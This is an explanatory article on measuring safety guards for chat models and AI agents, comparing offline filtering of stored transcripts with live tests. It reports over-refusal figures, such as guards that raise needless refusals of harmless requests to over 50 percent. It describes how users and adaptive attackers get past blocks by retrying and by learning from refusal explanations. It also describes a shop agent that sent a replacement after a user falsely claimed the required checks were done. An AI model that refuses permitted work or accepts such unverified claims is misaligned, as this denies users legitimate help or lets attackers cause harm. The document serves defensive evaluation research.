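The same logic applies to AI agents, which act by calling software tools. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) rescores saved guard decisions under a stricter blocking rule, without running the agents again. The rescoring ends each run before the first blocked call executes, and still counts an attack as successful if the violation came earlier. With the initial version of the guard, the stricter rule reduced attack success from 19.6 to 3.2 percent on one test set, but raised the share of harmless runs blocked from 3.6 to 14.6 percent. The 3.2 percent applies to a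 service that halts the agent at the first block; an agent that can try another action might do more harm.

### What changes after a block

A blocked user can give up, rephrase the request or open a new conversation. Carry-forward describes the first case. If a service closes blocked conversations, carry-forward can match its behaviour within each conversation exactly and still miss harm in the same user's next one. The new conversation starts with a clean history, and the user can leave out whatever triggered the flag. An evaluator concerned about determined users should therefore count goals instead of conversations, and record whether the user reached each goal in any conversation.

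The chat model's context also differs. In the raw transcript it includes the model's own earlier answer, while in the live system it may include a refusal instead, or nothing from that exchange. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes two guards for agents that differ in this respect. One removes the blocked call from the agent's history and returns an error message that explains how to fix the problem. The other leaves the blocked call in the history as an error. The first guard's blocks don't appear in the saved histories, so the researchers counted them from its separate log. A chat evaluation also needs a separate log if the service removes blocked turns.

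Refusals also give an attacker information. In one *TACT-Bench* episode with no external guard, a shop's AI agent explained which checks had to happen before it could replace a damaged item. The user answered as if the checks had already happened, and the agent sent the replacement. In another episode, Claude Opus 4.8 refused every version of a prohibited request over fifteen user messages, then completed the permitted alternative. Both users adapted to what the agent told them, so no one could have scripted either exchange in advance.

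### How retries add up

Suppose a blocked user retries, and each retry has a 0.1 probability of getting past the filter and producing a harmful response. If the retries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

The user gets the harmful response 41 percent of the time, while carry-forward records zero.

In the example of 100 conversations, suppose only the 25 users whose raw conversations turned harmful after the block keep trying. About ten of them would succeed within five retries, raising the share of conversations in which harmful content reaches the user from 22 to 32 percent.

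As with false flags, the result depends on whether the retries are independent. If 10 percent of blocked users can always get through and the rest never can, the success rate is 10 percent after five retries, the same as after one. If users learn from each refusal, the rate can exceed 41 percent. For example, if the chance of success rises from 0.10 on the first retry to 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 on the next four, 68 percent of users succeed.

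Filters that flag conversations early leave users the most turns to retry. A filter that flags every harmful conversation at turn 1 gets a perfect carry-forward score. In a five-turn conversation, though, its users still have four turns left, and if each turn has a 0.1 chance of producing a harmful response, 34 percent of them would get at least one. HRGuard's Postgate also flagged conversations early, so its near-zero harm rates depend heavily on whether a service would drop the later turns.

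*TRACE*, which is mainly about a chat model trained to reason about the user's intent before it answers, includes some data on repeated attempts. An automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each harmful goal, each a single message. The table compares the results with the success rates expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the success rate after three attempts.

| Chat model | After 3 attempts | After 5, observed | After 5, if independent | After 10, observed | After 10, if independent |
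|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TRACE training | 11.7% | 21.7% | 18.7% | 38.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 80.8% | 85.3% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with TRACE training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 16.7% | 18.1% |

*Share of harmful goals reached in TRACE's single-message tests. The columns for independent attempts are calculated from the rate after three.*

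The independence formula predicts success to within about four points for the two trained models. It overestimates success against the original models, probably because the goals still unmet after three attempts are the hardest ones. These attempts were not retries after a filter's block in the same conversation, so the percentages don't apply to such retries. They do show that a low success rate over a few attempts can more than triple over ten.

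### Evidence from conversations

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, compared turn-by-turn and full-transcript assessment of the same text. They wrote 300 conversations between a renter and a contact offering housing, 240 of them scams, and had five language models act as the renter's defender. In the turn-by-turn test, the defender assessed the conversation at up to five points, seeing the text so far and its own earlier assessments. Each time, it chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and identified what was wrong, such as a contact with no authority over the property. In the full-transcript test, it assessed the finished conversation once.

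| Defender | Correct cause, turn by turn | Correct cause, full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.3% | 63.3% |

*Share of 240 scams for which the defender identified the cause. The turn-by-turn figure requires the correct cause at the defender's first intervention.*

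Claude did better turn by turn and GPT-4o did better with the full transcript, each by 15 points or more. An evaluator therefore can't correct a full-transcript result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The format also affected whether GPT-4o intervened in the 60 scams where the contact had no control over the property. It intervened in 15 when it read them turn by turn. With the full transcripts, it chose "continue" for all 60, even though it correctly identified the cause in 18.

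The turn-by-turn defender has less text at each point, but it gets up to five chances and can see its earlier answers. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps between the two tests as differences between procedures, not as effects of the amount of text alone. The contact's messages were also fixed in advance, so no scammer reacted to a warning. The study concerns the second condition for exactness, that scores use only the text available at the time, and provides no evidence about retries.

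The main tests in *TRACE* covered seven multi-turn attack methods and allowed retries. In one comparison, whenever Llama Guard 3 flagged a response from an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, a refusal replaced it and the automated attackers carried on. A goal counted as reached if any attempt succeeded, and by this measure average attack success fell from 74.9 to 55.1 percent.

The guard's effect varied widely around that average. It cut one attack method's success rate from 80.8 to 25.8 percent but barely changed another's, from 90.8 to 89.2 percent. All seven methods allow several attempts, so retries alone can't explain why some got past the guard so much more easily than others. The guard also raised the attacker's effort per success, a benefit that a count of successes doesn't measure. For the method it handled best, that effort was 4.8 times as high as without a guard, though for two methods it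 did not rise at all.

This is closer to how a chat service works than any replay of stored text. However, real users may give up much sooner than automated attackers. The study also didn't run Llama Guard over the unguarded conversations, so its results don't show how much lower an offline estimate would have been.

Some live guards warn the chat model instead of blocking. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) tested classifiers that read the conversation at every turn. If a classifier flagged something, the system added a warning to the chat model's instructions and let the conversation continue. In the tests, a simulated user pursued a harmful goal in 132 scenarios and a harmless one in 146.

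| Guard | Harmful, Llama-3.1-8B | Needless refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful, GPT-5-mini | Needless refusals, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 61.4% | 21.9% | 12.9% | 21.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 29.5% | 55.5% | 6.1% | 53.4% |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 15.1% |

*Share of conversations with a harmful response, and share of harmless conversations with an unnecessary refusal. The two general-purpose classifiers read the user's query before the model responded.*

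TrajSafe, the researchers' own monitor, can also tell the chat model to ask about the user's purpose or steer towards a safer goal. With Llama-3.1-8B, it intervened on 40 percent of turns in the harmful scenarios, compared with 76 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard, and left about a third as many harmful conversations. WildGuard, itself a guardrail classifier, judged the conversations, so the harm rates may leave out kinds of harm it tends to miss.

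Post-hoc filtering can't estimate the effect of a warning, because the raw transcript doesn't contain the response the model would have given after it. Treating a flag as a block would overstate the warning's effect. With Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard 3 added warnings on 50 percent of turns on average, so it must have added at least one warning in at least 50 percent of the harmful scenarios. Since 61 percent of the harmful scenarios contained a harmful response, at least 12 percent had both a warning and a harmful response, although the published averages don't show which came first.

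### Evidence from tool-using agents

When a guard blocks an agent's action, the agent usually proposes another without waiting for anyone, so a retry is more likely than in a chat, where a person has to decide to try again. An agent's action can also cause harm by changing files or accounts, whereas a chat response causes harm mainly through what the user reads and does with it.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guards for agents that operate a computer. In the offline test, the guard saw a user's instruction, the current screen and one proposed action, and labelled the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview labelled 79.9 percent of 324 actions correctly. In the live test, the same guard checked every action of an agent doing 45 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as extra files that a careless action would delete. After a block, the agent got an explanation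 and could revise the action twice before the run ended.

| Outcome | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Task completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Run ended after repeated blocks | – | 2 |

*Live results in OSGuard, as numbers of tasks calculated from the published percentages.*

The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one, ended another unsafe run, and ended one that had been safe without it. A change of two runs in 45 could easily be due to chance.

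Retries probably don't explain most of the gap between 79.9 percent offline accuracy and almost no live improvement. The offline test contained many easy actions. Gemini labelled every action from the ordinary tasks correctly, but no guard did well on actions from the hazardous tasks. A chat filter's accuracy on a mixed set of messages is likewise a poor guide to its effect on the conversations where harm occurs, so the offline and live tests have to use the same scenarios.

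In *TACT-Bench*, a blocked action likewise returned an explanation and a permitted next step, and the episode continued. This let Policy-Guard later approve 54 percent of the authorised actions it had first blocked on harmless tasks. If the evaluator had stopped each harmless episode at its first block, false blocks would have appeared to do about three times as much damage.

The guard still reduced prohibited actions when the agent was allowed to continue. In adversarial episodes, the share with a forbidden call or an unauthorised change fell from 17.3 to 6.6 percent. But only 64.6 percent of the episodes in which the guard blocked something still reached the correct final state. Chat users can recover from false blocks in the same way if the service tells them enough to rephrase. The 54 percent figure shouldn't be used for chat, because many of the actions involved needed only the user's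 confirmation.

Recovery also depends on whether the task needs the blocked step. In a small pilot in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), every attacked run with a block still finished its legitimate task, because the blocked action wasn't part of it. The guard also blocked an upload in two harmless runs, and neither finished, because the task required the upload. Likewise, a chat user loses more when the guard blocks the answer they came for than when it blocks a digression.

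Explaining a rejection can help an attacker as well as an honest user. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard against attackers who tampered with what the agent read, and who read every rejection message and adapted to it. Each scenario had five attempts. When the guard gave a fixed message, the attackers reached 30.3 percent of their goals. When it explained each rejection, they reached 39.3 percent, while the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack rose only from 58.6 to 60.1 percent.

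If the five attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, those rates would correspond to about 7.0 and 9.5 percent per attempt. An evaluation with one attempt per scenario would need thousands of scenarios to detect that difference reliably. On a benchmark where the attacks are fixed and can't be adapted to the messages, explanations raised attack success only from 1.2 to 2.7 percent.

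Man and colleagues also developed a guard that learned from simulated attacks which information was safe to reveal. Attackers reached 31.1 percent of their goals against it, only slightly more than with the fixed message, and the agent completed 68.4 percent of legitimate tasks. So the wording of the refusal is part of the system under test, and an offline filter cannot measure its effect.

Results for another guard in the same study show how much testing on fixed attacks can overstate a filter's effectiveness. With the agent Qwen3-Next-80B, TS-Guard left an attack success rate of 5.3 percent on the fixed attacks and 54.6 percent against the adaptive attackers. Without a guard, the rates were 32.7 and 95.0 percent, so the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Relative to those baselines, the guard still cut the success rate by 84 percent for fixed attacks but only 43 percent for adaptive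 ones. Adaptation is only one possible reason for this gap, because the adaptive attackers also had five attempts instead of one and could alter the user's messages.

In most of these scenarios, the attacker is a third party and the user is honest. In chat, the person reading the refusal is usually the one who made the request, so a malicious user has at least as much opportunity to learn from it. Many chat services show a fixed refusal, which is closer to the 30.3 percent condition, but the rate itself is specific to these agents.

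### The case for each approach

Post-hoc filtering is better than live testing for comparing classifiers and thresholds, because it takes little compute and every filter gets the same text. For a service that ends flagged conversations, a live test would mostly repeat the offline result with more noise.

The main reason to run a live test is that A, the harm after the first block, can be large and cannot be determined from the raw transcripts. A live test also shows whether honest users get what they need after a false block, and how the refusal's wording affects honest users and attackers.

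A live result isn't necessarily closer to real use, because it depends on what the simulated user does after a refusal, which is hard to get right. A simulator told to leave after one refusal would make the live test agree with carry-forward, while one told never to give up could make almost any filter look weak. In tests of AI companions by Liao and colleagues, the rate of unsafe conversations varied more than threefold depending on which model played the user, even before any guard was involved.

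None of the studies above applied the same filter to the same conversations both offline and live, with a user who could react. An evaluator who wants to know how much the results differ for a particular service has to measure it.

### Filtering everything, then rerunning a sample

Filtering a finished transcript and testing a live guarded system work well together because the raw and guarded conversations are the same until the first flag, so only what follows the block needs a live test.

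1. Filter all the stored conversations with the carry-forward rule. Divide them into those that delivered harm before any flag, those that the filter blocked first, and those with neither.
2. Draw a random sample of the conversations that the filter blocked first.
3. Restart each one at its flagged turn. Show the simulated user the service's actual refusal, and give the chat model the history it would have in the real service.
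4. Keep the guard on and let the user continue for a fixed number of messages. Allow new conversations if the service does.
5. Have the same judge label every new response, then calculate the share of the sample in which the user received a harmful one.

If H is the share of all conversations with harm before any flag, B the share that the filter blocked first, and q the share of the sample with harm after the block, then:

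estimated live harm rate = H + B × q

The gap between the offline and live results is B × q.

For example, suppose an evaluator filters 1,000 conversations. In 80 of them, harm occurs before the filter blocks anything. In 400, the filter blocks before any harm occurs, and the other 520 have neither harm nor a block. Carry-forward gives a harm rate of 8 percent. The evaluator then reruns 100 of the 400 blocked conversations, with up to five more messages each, and 15 of them produce harm. The estimated live rate is 8 + 0.40 × 15, or 14 percent, which is 6 percentage points higher than the carry-forward rate, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 9 points for the difference.

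The rerun needs at most 500 new responses from the chat model. Drawing the 100 conversations from all 1,000 would have been less efficient, because only about 40 of them would have contained a block. If none of the 100 blocked conversations in the rerun had delivered harm, the true value of q could still be as high as 3 percent, which would make the gap about 1.2 points.

The log also shows how the gap grows with each retry. For example, 4 of the 100 users might succeed on the first retry and 15 within five, whereas the independence formula predicts 18 within five. Reporting the result after every retry lets readers choose the number that fits their users. It also helps to run the sample with two simulated users, one who gives up quickly and one who persists, and to report both results.

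The matched harmless conversations need the same treatment. Suppose the filter interrupts 40 of 1,000, and the evaluator reruns all 40. If 25 of those users get what they wanted after rephrasing, the filter interrupts 4 percent of harmless conversations, but only 1.5 percent fail permanently. If the service ended each conversation when the filter interrupted it, all 4 percent would fail.

Restarting at the flagged turn assumes that the conditions for exactness hold, so the evaluator should also run a smaller set of conversations live from the beginning. At each turn, among conversations with no earlier flag, the guard should flag the same share live as it did offline, to within chance. With 200 live conversations, chance could easily explain a difference between 40 percent flagged offline and 38 percent flagged live. A drop to 25 percent would point to a fault, such as the live classifier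 receiving less of the conversation than the offline one did.

The gap between offline and live results is specific to one combination of filter, threshold, refusal message and user. Lowering the threshold moves the first flag earlier and changes which retries get through, so the evaluator can't reuse reruns made at the old threshold. When the offline comparison leaves two or three good candidates, each needs its own live sample, preferably from the same starting conversations. A filter that leads by two points offline could lose that lead in live use if its users' second tries get through more often.
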